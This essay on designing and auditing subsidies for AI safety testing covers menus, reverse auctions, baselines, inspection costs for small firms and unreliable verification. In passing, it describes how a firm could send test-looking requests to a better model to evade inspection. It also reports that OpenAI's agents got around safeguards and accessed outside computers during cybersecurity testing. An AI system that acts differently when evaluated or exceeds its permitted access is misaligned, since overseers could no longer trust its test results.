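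The sponsor could make the high-cost firms economise by paying them $60,000 plus half of what they spend. They would then have no reason to spend more than $120,000. But a mid-cost firm could make $35,000 on those terms, so the fixed price would have to rise to $85,000 and the total to $9.55 million. Laffont and Tirole (1988), summing up their earlier paper, describe this trade-off between getting firms to reveal their costs and getting the work done efficiently. In their solution, the firm bears a constant share of any overrun.

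Even this menu does little about the willing firms, because their accounts show the same $50,000 of spending as those of the mid-cost firms. No account records the customers they would have lost without the test.

The sponsor must also know roughly how many firms of each kind there are and what each package costs them. Ferraro could not find any conservation scheme that used such a menu, and quotes a textbook passage on how hard even trained readers find research on contracts. A sponsor could probably manage two packages, but a finely graded menu for a new kind of safety test seems infeasible because nobody yet knows the costs.

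Menus work less well when the sponsor offers a new one every year. A firm that accepts the fixed price reveals that its costs are low, so it may expect a lower price next time. Economists call this ratcheting (Laffont and Tirole 1988). A low-cost firm can protect itself by initially choosing the package meant for high-cost firms. The sponsor could promise to keep the terms for several years, but then it couldn't correct mistakes in the first menu during that time.

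### Checking what firms say about their costs

The inspections in the basic contract check whether a firm did the work. Before work begins, a sponsor can also check whether the firm has exaggerated its costs, as the US Defense Contract Audit Agency does for military suppliers. Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Inspection*, work out how to combine such checks with a menu.

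In this scheme, each firm reports its cost. If the buyer doesn't check the report, it pays exactly the reported amount, so an honest firm makes no profit. If the buyer checks and finds the report truthful, it adds a bonus. A firm caught lying makes nothing. The bonus works like the rebates in Border and Sobel's audit model.

Suppose the sponsor checks half of the $120,000 claims, at $20,000 per check. A mid-cost firm that claims $120,000 would gain $70,000 half of the time, or $35,000 on average. The sponsor therefore has to offer that firm $35,000 for honesty and, by the same reasoning, each willing firm $60,000. It checks one in ten of the lower claims to pay the bonuses. The scheme costs about $9 million, compared with $12 million without the checks, and adds 60 thorough tests.

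If the sponsor raised the ordinary payment for a $50,000 claim, willing firms would make the same claim, so it has to pay the extra money as a bonus after a check. But if the sponsor checks one firm in ten, a willing firm that admits it would run the test for nothing has a 10% chance of receiving $600,000, which a minister would probably struggle to defend.

Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann prove that the buyer should never check any report with certainty, however cheap the checks are. Firms with low enough costs do the full amount of work whether or not the buyer checks them, but firms with higher costs do too little when unchecked. Checking higher claims more often is not always best for the buyer.

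These results assume that a check reveals the firm's true cost. An auditor can establish what a firm paid its clinicians, but would have to work out what a willing firm would have done without the scheme to find its net cost. Checks on costs therefore seem more useful for separating mid-cost from high-cost firms than for finding willing ones.

The sponsor may be tempted to skip these checks too. In *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) studies this temptation in a model without payments, where a regulator sets pollution standards for a firm whose technology it can't see. If the regulator can commit to its standards and its inspections, it inspects at random and rewards an honest firm with a looser standard. If it can commit only to the standards, random inspection no longer helps, and the regulator does best by always inspecting certain claims.

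Ahmadzadeh's regulator makes this threat believable by committing to a standard so strict that the firm would refuse it if no inspection took place. Skipping the inspection would leave the regulator with nothing. A sponsor might borrow the idea by ruling that no claim for the higher payment is valid until someone has checked it. The sponsor could still save money by cancelling a check, but it would also lose the safety test.

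### Asking firms to bid

In a reverse auction, firms state how much they want for the work and the sponsor accepts the lowest bids. The sponsor learns something about how costs vary from the bids, so it does not need to know this beforehand. If every winner receives the lowest rejected bid, a firm offering a single test can do no better than bid its true cost, since a higher bid could lose it the contract but wouldn't raise what it is paid.

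Honest bidding does not solve the additionality problem. If the sponsor in the example buys 40 tests, all 40 contracts go to the willing firms. Each is paid the lowest rejected bid, $50,000, so the sponsor spends $2 million and adds no tests. If it buys 60, it spends $3 million and adds only 20. If it buys 70, the lowest rejected bid rises to $120,000 and the total cost to $8.4 million.

Paying each winner its own bid saves less than it appears to, because firms then overstate their costs. A willing firm that expects the sponsor to accept bids up to $50,000 will ask for slightly less than that. Its rent depends on how well it guesses the limit, and its guesses will improve each year. Ferraro describes evidence that American farmers learned the highest accepted bid over successive auctions in the 1980s. Once everyone knows that figure, the auction is little different from a fixed payment.

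Auctions can still be better than a fixed payment when the sponsor has no idea what price to offer. Ferraro cites simulations of payments to landowners in which auctions were 16% to 29% more efficient. Auctions also need enough bidders to prevent collusion, which is plausible for deployers but not for the handful of frontier developers.

An auction can also reward safety instead of a low price. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) describes an auction in which firms submit models to a regulator, which bans any that fall below a minimum level of compliance. The regulator pairs the rest at random and gives a reward, such as a tax credit, for the more compliant model in each pair. The reward leads firms to go beyond the minimum. In the paper's experiments, compliance was 20% higher than under simpler rules.

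Bornstein and colleagues assume that a given level of compliance costs every firm the same. If costs differ, the reward will tend to go to firms that can improve cheaply, including those that would have improved anyway. The loser in each pair also spends money on safety without receiving the reward, which may deter firms with little cash.

### Paying only for improvement

The most direct way to avoid paying willing firms is to pay only for work beyond what a firm did in the past. If all 40 willing firms already run the test and the sponsor can see this, only the 30 mid-cost firms receive the $50,000 payment. The total falls from $3.5 million to $1.5 million, and none of it is rent.

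A baseline measures what a firm did in the past, so it can't establish what the firm would have done without a subsidy, which additionality depends on. A growing company will usually spend more on testing than it did last year, even without a subsidy. The US research tax credit applies only above a base amount in order to target additional research, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* concludes that it does this no better than a flat credit would.

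Firms can also lower their baselines on purpose. Suppose a sponsor repays 25% of any increase over the previous year's spending. A proposed US credit described in Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) has a similar rule. A firm that normally spends $100,000 a year on testing could instead alternate between spending nothing one year and $200,000 the next. It would collect $50,000 every two years without doing any extra testing, and its product would go untested every other year.

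An honest firm gains little from the same rule. If it spends an extra $100,000 this year, it receives $25,000. But its baseline also rises by $100,000, which cuts next year's payment by $25,000 if its spending is still growing. At 10% interest, its net gain is about $2,300. The sponsor can avoid this by setting a permanent baseline from the firm's spending in years before anyone knew about the scheme. However, a baseline from several years ago is of little use for an AI company that has since grown tenfold, and a new firm has no earlier spending to use.

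A real case of manipulation comes from New England's electricity market, where the grid operator paid large customers for using less power than their baseline. A mill can inflate its baseline by running its own generators less, and so drawing more from the grid, while the operator measures its normal use. Staff at the US energy regulator, FERC (2013), concluded that a paper company called Rumford had kept its baseline from adjusting for more than six months, so that consumers paid $3.3 million for reductions that never occurred.

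Rumford agreed to return $2.8 million and pay a $10 million penalty, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation of ISO New England*. Electricity meters are far more reliable than records of safety testing, in which a firm can relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. An AI sponsor should therefore expect more manipulation than the grid operator faced, and more difficulty proving it.

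Paying for improvement over a baseline also penalises firms that acted early, because a careless firm gets paid to catch up with a rival that has tested carefully for years and gets nothing.

### The cheapest firms may be the wrong ones

So far the example has assumed that the test is equally valuable at every firm, which is unrealistic. Suppose the 30 mid-cost firms make chatbots for travel agencies, and the test prevents $40,000 of expected harm at each. The 30 high-cost firms make medical software, where testing takes clinicians' time, and the test prevents $400,000 of expected harm at each. Of the 40 willing firms, ten make medical software and the other 30 make travel chatbots.

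Paying $50,000 to any firm that runs the test still adds tests at the lowest price, $117,000 each. But the added tests are all by travel firms, so the sponsor spends $3.5 million to prevent $1.2 million of harm. If it instead pays $120,000, and only to medical firms, each added test costs $160,000, but the sponsor spends $4.8 million to prevent $12 million of harm. To do this, it needs to know what each firm sells but not the firm's costs.

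Ferraro explains that choosing suppliers by price alone gets most of the value if the cheapest ones also provide the greatest benefit, or if costs vary far more than benefits do. With AI, the suppliers that provide the greatest benefit seem likely to cost more in many cases, because products that can injure people need more expensive tests.

When a sponsor can't see how dangerous a product is, it may want unsafe firms to reveal themselves by staying away. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies licences for this purpose. A firm pays an entry fee, and the price it may charge depends on its test results, so only a firm with a compliant system expects to recover the fee. The paper proves that a regulator can perfectly separate compliant firms from non-compliant ones only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails.

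Many sensible rules do not meet this condition. Suppose a transcription product must be more than 80% accurate for each of two accents. A firm has two systems, one that scores 95% and 75% on the two accents and another that scores 75% and 95%. Each system fails on its own, but if the firm picks one at random for each patient, it averages 85% on both accents and passes. A regulator that blocks this trick will also reject an honest firm whose single system scores 85% on both. Singh and colleagues warn that checklists with several requirements typically have this weakness.

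A sponsor that can estimate harm can rank bids by value for money instead of price. *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets* (Aspelund and Russo, 2024) studies auctions in which the US government pays farmers to take cropland out of production. It shows that the benefit of a contract should be calculated as the value of the conservation multiplied by the chance that the farmer would not have conserved anyway.

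In the AI example, a quarter of the medical firms would run the test unpaid, so a $120,000 contract with one of them prevents $300,000 of harm on average. Half of the travel firms would run it unpaid, so a $50,000 contract with one of them prevents only $20,000 of harm on average.

Aspelund and Russo found that the farmers who asked for the least money were also less likely to be changing their behaviour, and that three-quarters of those who only just won a contract would have conserved without it. They estimate that scoring bids to account for this, using visible facts such as soil quality, would close 41% of the gap between the existing auction and an ideal one. A textbook auction that would be efficient if every farmer conserved only when paid would do worse than the existing one.

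If the scoring rule is published, firms that know they will rank near the top can ask for more money. Ferraro describes a laboratory experiment in which sellers who knew their land was especially valuable raised their prices substantially. A medical software firm in the same position could ask for far more than $120,000. A maximum payment for each type of product would limit this, but if the sponsor sets it too low, the firms with the most dangerous products will stay out.

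The sponsor has to judge additionality from facts that a firm can't easily change, such as whether the law already requires the test or whether similar firms run it without being paid. If it instead rejected every bid below $50,000 because those firms would probably run the test anyway, they would raise their bids to $50,000.

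## Small firms and the fixed cost of inspection

An inspector has to understand the product, read the records and question the staff, which takes nearly as long at a firm of five people as at a firm of fifty. The $20,000 inspection in the earlier examples was a minor expense compared with a $100,000 clinical test, but not compared with the much cheaper test that a small firm needs.

### The smallest firm worth enrolling

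Suppose, again with invented figures, that a small firm sells note-writing software to physiotherapists. Testing the product each year costs the firm $10,000. The firm owns very little, so the sponsor can collect a penalty of only $5,000 on top of the returned payment. An inspection still costs $20,000 and detects cheating 80% of the time.

If the sponsor pays exactly $10,000, it has to inspect 83% of the time to make cheating unprofitable. The cheapest contract pays $10,800 and inspects 79% of the time, for a total of $26,600, or 2.7 times the cost of the test. The larger firm's contract, with its $400,000 penalty, cost only 1.05 times as much as the test. The small firm's contract costs more relative to the test partly because inspection is expensive compared with the work, and partly because the firm has so little to lose that the sponsor must inspect it three times as often.

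Whether the small firm is worth enrolling depends on how much harm the test prevents. Suppose the test prevents $2 of expected harm for every $1 it costs, and the penalty is always half the cost of the test. A sponsor that pays the exact cost then has to inspect 83% of the time whatever the firm's size, so it spends $16,700 on inspection for each firm. Enrolling the firm is worthwhile only if the test's benefit beyond its own cost exceeds this amount:

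k × (b − 1) > p × m

Here b is the harm prevented per dollar of safety work. With b = 2, the test must cost at least $16,700, so the physiotherapy firm is too small to qualify. If b were 3, the minimum would fall to about $8,300 and the firm would qualify.

| Cost of an inspection | Payment | Inspection probability | Total cost for a $10,000 test | Smallest test worth buying (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
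| $20,000 | $10,800 | 79% | $26,600 | $16,700 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 83% | $18,300 | $8,300 |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | 83% | $14,200 | $4,200 |
| $2,000 | $10,000 | 83% | $11,700 | $1,700 |

Halving the cost of an inspection also halves the size of the smallest test worth buying. A sponsor that wants to reach small firms should therefore look for cheaper ways to inspect them before it considers paying them more.

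### A fixed number of inspections

Many sponsors will have a fixed inspection budget. Suppose a sponsor can afford 40 inspections a year and enrols 100 firms like the physiotherapy firm, paying each $10,000. Each firm then has a 40% chance of being inspected, so a firm that takes the payment and skips the test saves $10,000 and expects to lose $4,800. If every firm responds to these incentives, none will run the test. The sponsor would do better to enrol only 48 firms, because each would then have an 83% chance of being inspected and all 48 would run the test.

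This follows the reasoning in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2002). In its example, a false tax deduction is worth $100 and carries a $1,000 penalty. If the tax office audits everyone 6% of the time, everyone cheats. If it instead audits people whose surnames begin with A to M 12% of the time and ignores the rest, half the population becomes honest and the other half behaves no worse than before. Unlike a tax office, which has to leave that other half alone, a sponsor can decline to pay the firms it doesn't inspect.

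Firms must know which group they are in, so a sponsor that picks its 48 firms by lottery should do so before the work is due. Lando and Shavell also explain that focusing on one group has no advantage if the authority can buy more inspections at a constant price, because if inspecting one group closely is worth the money, so is inspecting everyone closely.

*Optimal enforcement policy and firms' emissions and compliance with environmental taxes* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2006) finds that when firms differ, an agency with a limited budget can minimise total pollution by concentrating inspections on firms that are easy to check and have little to gain by cheating. But the model counts a ton of pollution the same whoever emits it. An AI sponsor that followed the rule strictly might inspect travel chatbots, whose logs are simple, and ignore medical software, even if its errors could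 do more harm.

Their model has a more encouraging result for small budgets. Firms under light inspection still report no pollution, but they pollute less because the fine grows with the amount they hide. Similarly, if a sponsor's penalty rises with the amount of missing work, a firm that expects few inspections may run half the test and claim to have run all of it, which is dishonest but better than running no test.

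A flat, unaudited payment for safety testing gives a firm no reason to test, though it may be simpler than checking small claims. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, find that a similar scheme is optimal when a payer can audit only a fixed number of people. Anyone who asks for less than a cutoff receives a flat amount without an audit. Larger requests are subject to random audits, and the largest are the most likely to be audited. However, these audits establish how much each person should receive, not whether anyone has done any work.

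### Closer inspection of past offenders

A sponsor can also decide how often to inspect a firm based on its record. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed a model with two groups of firms. The agency inspects the first group rarely and imposes light fines, and it inspects the second group often and imposes heavy ones. A firm in the first group that is caught breaking the rules moves to the second, and a firm in the second group that passes an inspection has some chance of returning to the first.

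*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested this model on 114 undergraduates. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars. Participants in the strict group faced a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300, so a violation cost them only 150 on average. But complying gave them a 45% chance of returning to the lenient group, where the average fine was just 10. The model predicts that participants will always comply in the strict group to get out of it, and always violate in the lenient group.

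The participants behaved roughly like this, though less consistently. They broke the rules 89% of the time in the lenient group and 37% of the time in the strict one. When the experimenters cut the chance of release after a passed inspection from 90% to 10%, the violation rate in the strict group rose to 81%. Cason and Gangadharan conclude that people choose the more profitable option more often, but not every time.

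The US Environmental Protection Agency imposes higher fines and closer scrutiny on repeat offenders. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that if the agency stopped doing so but kept total fines constant, damage from air pollution would rise by 164%.

Harrington's scheme is less attractive to a sponsor who pays for compliance. With the experiment's figures, the model predicts that a firm will spend 69% of its time in the lenient group, breaking the rules. For a regulator with small fines and few inspectors, compliance 31% of the time may be a good outcome, because the regulator pays nothing for it. A sponsor would be paying for the test every year and getting it less than one year in three. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, also points out that the result depends heavily on every firm being identical and having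 known costs.

A sponsor can also use a firm's record by making the scheme profitable and expelling firms that fail. Suppose it pays the physiotherapy firm $13,500 for the $10,000 test, and the firm values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's. Expulsion then costs the firm $31,500 in future profits, on top of the returned payment and the penalty. The sponsor needs to inspect only 25% of the time, and its total cost falls from $26,600 to $18,500.

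This works badly for firms that may not last. If a firm has only a 50% chance of surviving each year, the best version of the same contract costs $24,900, which is barely an improvement. An expelled owner might also register a new company. And if honest firms sometimes fail inspections, permanent expulsion eventually removes every firm. Cason and Gangadharan mention a similar problem with schemes that have a permanent group for habitual offenders.

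One inspection can also cover several years. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier experiment in which audits of past years deterred cheating better than the threat of audits in future years. Under the threat of future audits, people caught cheating could behave until the extra audits stopped. An AI firm can keep its test files for a later inspection, whereas past emissions are usually impossible to measure. If the sponsor inspected the physiotherapy firm every third year and paid for all three tests afterwards, the cost would be $17,500 a year. However, the firm would have to finance three tests until then, and patients might use an untested product for three years before anyone noticed.

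### A cheap check before an expensive one

Suppose a sponsor can run an automatic check of a firm's test logs for $2,000. The check flags 90% of the firms that skipped the test, but also 20% of those that ran it. The sponsor sends an inspector only to flagged firms, and takes money back only from those that fail the full inspection. The two stages catch 72% of the firms that skipped the test, slightly fewer than a full inspection alone. But checking an honest firm costs $6,000 on average instead of $20,000.

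Under this arrangement, the sponsor pays the physiotherapy firm $10,000, checks it 93% of the time and spends $15,600 in total. The smallest test worth buying falls from $16,700 to $5,600. The saving depends mainly on how often the cheap check flags honest firms. If it flagged half of them, the total would rise to $21,100.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies two-stage checks for customers who buy text or code from an AI provider and worry that it will secretly use a cheaper model. A customer might first look at the length of an answer, which costs nothing, and then decide whether to pay a person to judge it. In experiments on question answering and coding, contracts that allowed this choice did better than contracts that did not.

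Saig and colleagues prove that when the two checks are independent and the customer wants the best model, the customer need pay for only one combination of results. If the first check rules out that combination, the provider gets nothing, so there is no reason to run the expensive second check. The provider in their analysis, like many small firms, can't pay a penalty. A sponsor dealing with such firms might therefore do better to refuse payment after a bad first result and fully inspect only the firms that could still qualify for payment. But an honest firm that was unlucky in the first check would lose its payment without a full inspection.

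Neither check is needed if firms admit they skipped the work. Regulators rely heavily on such reports. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, cites a finding that US state agencies required 84% of water polluters to report on themselves. He also summarises the standard argument for self-reporting: nobody has to spend money detecting a violation that the violator has already disclosed.

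A small firm might miss its yearly test because its only clinician has left. Under the contract that pays exactly $10,000, the firm expects to do no better by hiding the missed test than by admitting it and giving up the payment. Each admission saves the sponsor $16,700 in expected inspection costs. The sponsor still has to inspect the remaining firms as often as before, because firms would expect to gain from hiding a missed test if inspections were less frequent.

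The payment program should not let firms keep part of the money for admitting that they skipped a test, because they could then profit by skipping it and saying so. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct*, warn that in corporate law, reducing penalties for companies that report themselves can similarly make misconduct more profitable and increase the harm.

### Buying the service instead

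For some practices, the sponsor can hire a testing company instead of paying each small firm. Suppose it pays one company $1 million to test the products of 100 small firms, and inspects that company once a year at a cost of $50,000. The total is $10,500 per firm, less than half the cost of paying and inspecting each firm separately. The testing company may also do the work more cheaply, because it can reuse the same recordings and software.

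This works for tasks that an outsider can do, such as running a product on a standard set of recordings, but not for tasks that depend on what people do every day. A sponsor can give a clinic free software for reporting errors but can't make the staff use it. If the software records its own use, the sponsor can at least pay for use instead of installation, though staff could still click through the reports without reading them.

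A mistake in a shared service also affects every firm that uses it. If the testing company's recordings include no speakers with a particular accent, all 100 products will pass without anyone having tested them on that accent.

### Leaving the checks to someone else

Other companies already hold some of the evidence an inspector would have to collect. If one of them can check a small firm for $2,000, the sponsor's total cost falls to $11,700, plus whatever it spends on supervising the company that does the checking.

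The model's developer is the most obvious candidate. Many deployers use a model through an application programming interface (API), so their requests run on the developer's or its partner's computers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests that developers could watch how customers modify a model, look for damage to its safeguards, and cut off or report customers who break the rules. But a developer can't see whether a physiotherapist reads each note before signing it.

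A developer sees much less when customers run the model themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the developer Cohere as saying that customers are responsible for monitoring when they deploy its systems privately or on other companies' platforms. If a developer publishes its model for anyone to download, it may not even know who the users are. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes copies circulating everywhere from popular hosting sites to dark-web forums. A developer can hide an identifying pattern in the model's parameters, which may help investigators after an accident, but they can learn little from it about how carefully a deployer behaved beforehand.

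Cloud companies know who pays the bill and how much computing each customer uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. The proposal targets customers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and deliberately exempts small ones. A cloud company can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model, but a $10,000 safety test would hardly show up in the bill. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that critics consider identity checks on cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules, and that even dangerous uses may need too little computing to stand out. For small deployers, confirming that monitoring software is switched on may be the most useful check a cloud company could make.

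Insurers can ask for documents that neither developers nor cloud companies see, and they lose money when a customer causes harm. Trout notes that they can charge careful firms less, require certain precautions, and refuse claims from firms that broke the policy's terms. But an insurer faces the same fixed cost of inspection as the sponsor. If a small firm pays $3,000 a year for its policy, the insurer will not spend $20,000 inspecting it, and will probably send a questionnaire instead. Trout also finds that insurers can do much less to reduce small risks and ordinary product faults, and expects them to do the most good by covering a few large developers against catastrophes, which would leave out most of the firms in this section.

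Each of these companies also has a reason to overlook problems. A developer or cloud company that reports a customer loses that customer's business. An insurer that asks difficult questions may lose the sale to one that doesn't. Trout cites cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes or hide information. On the other hand, Williams and colleagues warn that developers who are responsible for what their customers do may forbid harmless modifications along with dangerous ones.

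The sponsor can partly address this by repeating some of the developer's checks. Suppose a developer makes 83 checks a year and the sponsor repeats five of them, chosen at random. If reporting a dishonest customer would cost the developer $30,000 in lost business, deterring it from hiding one takes a penalty of about $500,000. The physiotherapy firm could never pay that much, but a large developer could. The main financial advantage of delegation is that the penalty falls on one firm that can pay it instead of many that can't. The calculation assumes that a repeated check always exposes a false report, and the next section considers less reliable checks.

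### Paying a group for its results

A sponsor can also save on inspections by treating several small firms as one. Suppose it can see the total number of errors that patients report across five firms' products, but not how many come from each. It offers the group $10,000 for the improvement from each test, divided equally. A firm that runs a test spends $10,000 and receives only $2,000. Each firm would therefore rather leave the testing to the others, which economists call free-riding, and none of them runs a test.

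To make testing worthwhile, the sponsor would have to pay every firm $10,000 for each test's worth of improvement, regardless of which firm produced it. If five firms ran five tests in total, each firm would receive $50,000, and the sponsor would pay $250,000 for $50,000 of work. It could recover the excess by charging each firm $40,000 to join, but few small firms could pay that much upfront.

It could instead pay each firm $10,000 only if the group achieves the full improvement. A firm that expects the other four to test would have a reason to test too. But a firm that expects even one of them to skip the test has no reason to test, so all five may end up not testing. Random variation in errors makes this worse, because even a careful group may miss the target. Firms may also spend money arguing about who caused the errors. Heyes describes a model in which two polluters try to shift the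 blame for shared damage onto each other, and both end up polluting more.

The sponsor could instead inspect one of the five firms at random and make all five repay and pay the penalty if that firm fails. This works very well if the firms act together. The sponsor needs to inspect one member of the group 83% of the time, and its total cost is only $13,300 per firm. But if each firm decides alone, a firm that skips the test saves $10,000 and expects to lose only $2,000, while adding $8,000 to the other four firms' combined expected losses.

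Group payments therefore depend on whether the members can watch and discipline each other. Five clinics with the same owner probably can, and so might members of a trade association that can expel them. Five software firms that compete for the same customers probably can't, and may be unwilling to show each other their records.

### Exempting small firms

The simplest response to the cost of inspection is not to inspect small firms. Tax authorities often come close to this. In Italy, micro and small firms face a 3% chance of inspection, medium-sized firms 14% and large firms 32%, according to figures cited in *Size-Dependent Enforcement, Tax Evasion and Dimensional Trap* (Coppier, Michetti and Scaccia, 2025). In the paper's model, a firm that evades tax may stop investing because growth would bring more inspections. Raising the fine can make this worse unless the tax authority also adjusts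 inspection rates.

Real firms appear to respond to such thresholds. Coppier and colleagues review studies in which Spanish firms reported revenue just below the level that triggered closer scrutiny, Peruvian firms shrank or split to avoid rules for firms with 20 or more employees, and Indian firms subcontracted production to stay small. But a study of German firms found no clustering just below the threshold. How strongly firms respond probably depends on how much they save by staying below the threshold and how easily they can change the number that the authority measures.

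A subsidy scheme is open to fraud if the sponsor pays small firms without inspecting them. Suppose the sponsor does not check claims below $12,000. A firm with $30,000 of testing to do could split into three companies, claim $10,000 for each and do no testing. If the sponsor neither pays nor inspects small firms, they have little reason to stay small, because an honest firm's payment barely exceeds its costs.

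Splitting also reduces the penalty the sponsor can collect. Heyes cites evidence that large US corporations put their most environmentally risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets. A sponsor can treat companies with the same owner as one firm. It can also raise the chance of inspection gradually with the amount claimed, so that no firm gains much by staying just below a threshold.

Headcount is an especially poor measure of risk in AI, since a handful of people can run a product that thousands of clinics use. Williams and colleagues suggest that any criterion for exempting firms should track risk closely, be easy to measure and hard to manipulate, and not cover too many firms. They consider several alternatives to headcount, such as how much computing power a firm used to modify a model. This measure might identify firms that have made a model more capable, but it would miss a small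 medical product that relies on an unmodified model.

Exempting small firms can also leave most of the preventable harm in place. Suppose 1,000 small firms could each prevent $20,000 of expected harm with a $10,000 test, while 20 large firms could each prevent $200,000. The small firms then account for $20 million of preventable harm and the large ones for $4 million. If an inspection costs $20,000, enrolling all the small firms costs $26.6 million, which is more than the harm it would prevent, so exempting them is the right decision. If an inspection costs $2,000, enrolling them costs only $11.7 million, and exempting them is a mistake.

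The 1,000 firms may also build on the same few models, so many of their products could fail in the same way at the same time. A careful test of a few products may reveal a shared fault, so the sponsor does not need to enrol every firm to find it. Finding faults that come from a firm's own modifications or its customers' habits requires checking each firm. A sponsor that can't afford to check them all should choose firms by what their products do. It could leave out a 200-person company that makes a travel chatbot and still enrol a five-person company whose software records patients' medication.

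## Safety practices that can only be partly verified

In the earlier examples, a firm either ran a safety test or didn't, and a firm that ran it always passed inspection. Real safety work is harder to judge because a firm can do it carelessly and still have records that look much like a careful firm's. For example, it can test its product on the easiest recordings, or have one clinician approve 300 notes in an afternoon.

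### What an outsider can establish

An inspector visiting the medical software firm might try to establish any of four things, each harder than the last.

| What the inspector establishes | Evidence | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | A written test plan | Nobody followed the plan |
| A test took place | Dated logs and recordings | The firm chose easy recordings |
| The firm tested carefully | The inspector gets similar results on fresh recordings | The firm found a fault and never fixed it |
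| Risk fell | Fewer wrong drugs in patients' notes | Luck, or better microphones, explains the fall |

Some safety practices are easier to verify than others. Access security is fairly easy to check, because an inspector can try to log in with a former employee's password. Human review is much harder to check, because when a doctor approves a note, the software records that she clicked "approve" but not whether she read it. When a developer searches a new model for dangerous abilities and reports finding none, the model may have none, or the developer may not have searched thoroughly.

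Current law often requires documents without checking the practices they describe. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But according to the campaign group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law includes no systematic way to verify that they follow it. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Even documents are useful only if someone looks for them, as Ontario's purchase of note-taking software showed.

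Testing the product itself reveals more, but outsiders usually see only a system's answers to a limited set of questions, and Singh and colleagues point out that a model that fails on one sample may pass on another. Firms can also treat inspectors differently from customers. *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024) describes how Volkswagen wrote software to evade emissions tests because equipment that met the standard cost more. An AI firm could similarly send any request that looks like a test to a better model.

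Whether risk fell is the hardest thing to establish. The law professor Yonathan Arbel notes in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) that scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how safely a system behaves, rise strongly with the system's general ability, so a higher score may mean only that the developer built a more capable model. Arbel supports subsidies for safety research, but he calls the difficulty of telling it apart from ordinary development the most serious objection to them. He replies that developers already have all the incentive they need to improve capabilities, so it would be irrational to devise an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy. But the scheme need not be elaborate, because a developer that was going to train a more capable model anyway only has to report its higher safety score.

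Developers may not know the risks of their own systems. According to the regulatory news service MLex (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got around safeguards during cybersecurity testing and accessed outside computers. MLex says such surprises make policymakers less willing to let companies assess their own safety. These surprises are also a reason to expect less of outside auditors, who know less about the system than its developer does.

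### Inspections that fail honest firms

Let f be the false alarm rate, the chance that an inspection fails a firm that did the work. Such a firm now expects to lose p × f × (s + F), so the participation constraint becomes:

s − p × f × (s + F) ≥ k

A firm that cheats still loses s + F with probability p × d. But a firm that works loses it with probability p × f, so only the difference between the two deters cheating. The incentive constraint becomes:

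p × (d − f) × (s + F) ≥ k

The cheapest contract usually meets both conditions exactly. The incentive constraint then gives p × (s + F) = k / (d − f), and substituting this into the participation constraint gives the payment:

s = k + f × k / (d − f) = k × d / (d − f)

If a test costs $100,000 and inspections catch 80% of cheats, the sponsor must pay $114,000 when the false alarm rate is 10% and $200,000 when it is 40%. These payments work only with a penalty of at least $29,000 in the 10% case and $50,000 in the 40% case. Without a penalty, the sponsor has to inspect every time and pay k / (d − f), where k is the cost of the test, d is the share of cheats caught, and f is the false alarm rate. That comes to about $143,000 in the 10% case and $250,000 in the 40% case. If inspections fail honest firms as often as cheats, no payment works.

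The table uses the earlier inspection cost of $20,000. Total costs are net of the money the sponsor takes back from honest firms that fail.

| False alarm rate | Payment, with $400,000 penalty | Inspection probability | Total cost | Payment, with no penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | 25% | $105,000 | $125,000 | $145,000 |
| 10% | $114,000 | 28% | $105,600 | $143,000 | $148,600 |
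| 40% | $200,000 | 42% | $108,300 | $250,000 | $170,000 |

With the large penalty, false alarms seem to cost the sponsor almost nothing, because it pays each firm $200,000 and then takes $600,000 from one honest firm in six. A firm that began with $500,000, ran the test properly and was penalized anyway would have nothing left. Few owners would sign such a contract. The sponsor also profits from its own mistakes, which gives it little reason to listen to appeals.

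Long checklists can produce a high false alarm rate. If each of ten items wrongly fails 5% of honest firms, and the errors are independent, about 40% of honest firms will fail at least one item. A sponsor that fails firms for a single missed item should therefore keep its list short.

Larger test samples also lower the payment needed, because fewer firms pass or fail by luck. Suppose a product passes if it gets at least 90% of test recordings right. Careful firms' products have a true accuracy of 92%, and careless firms' products have a true accuracy of 88%. With 100 recordings, about 18% of careful firms fail and about a third of careless ones pass. With 400 recordings, about 6% of careful firms fail and 12% of careless ones pass. The payment needed for $100,000 of work falls from $136,000 to $107,000.

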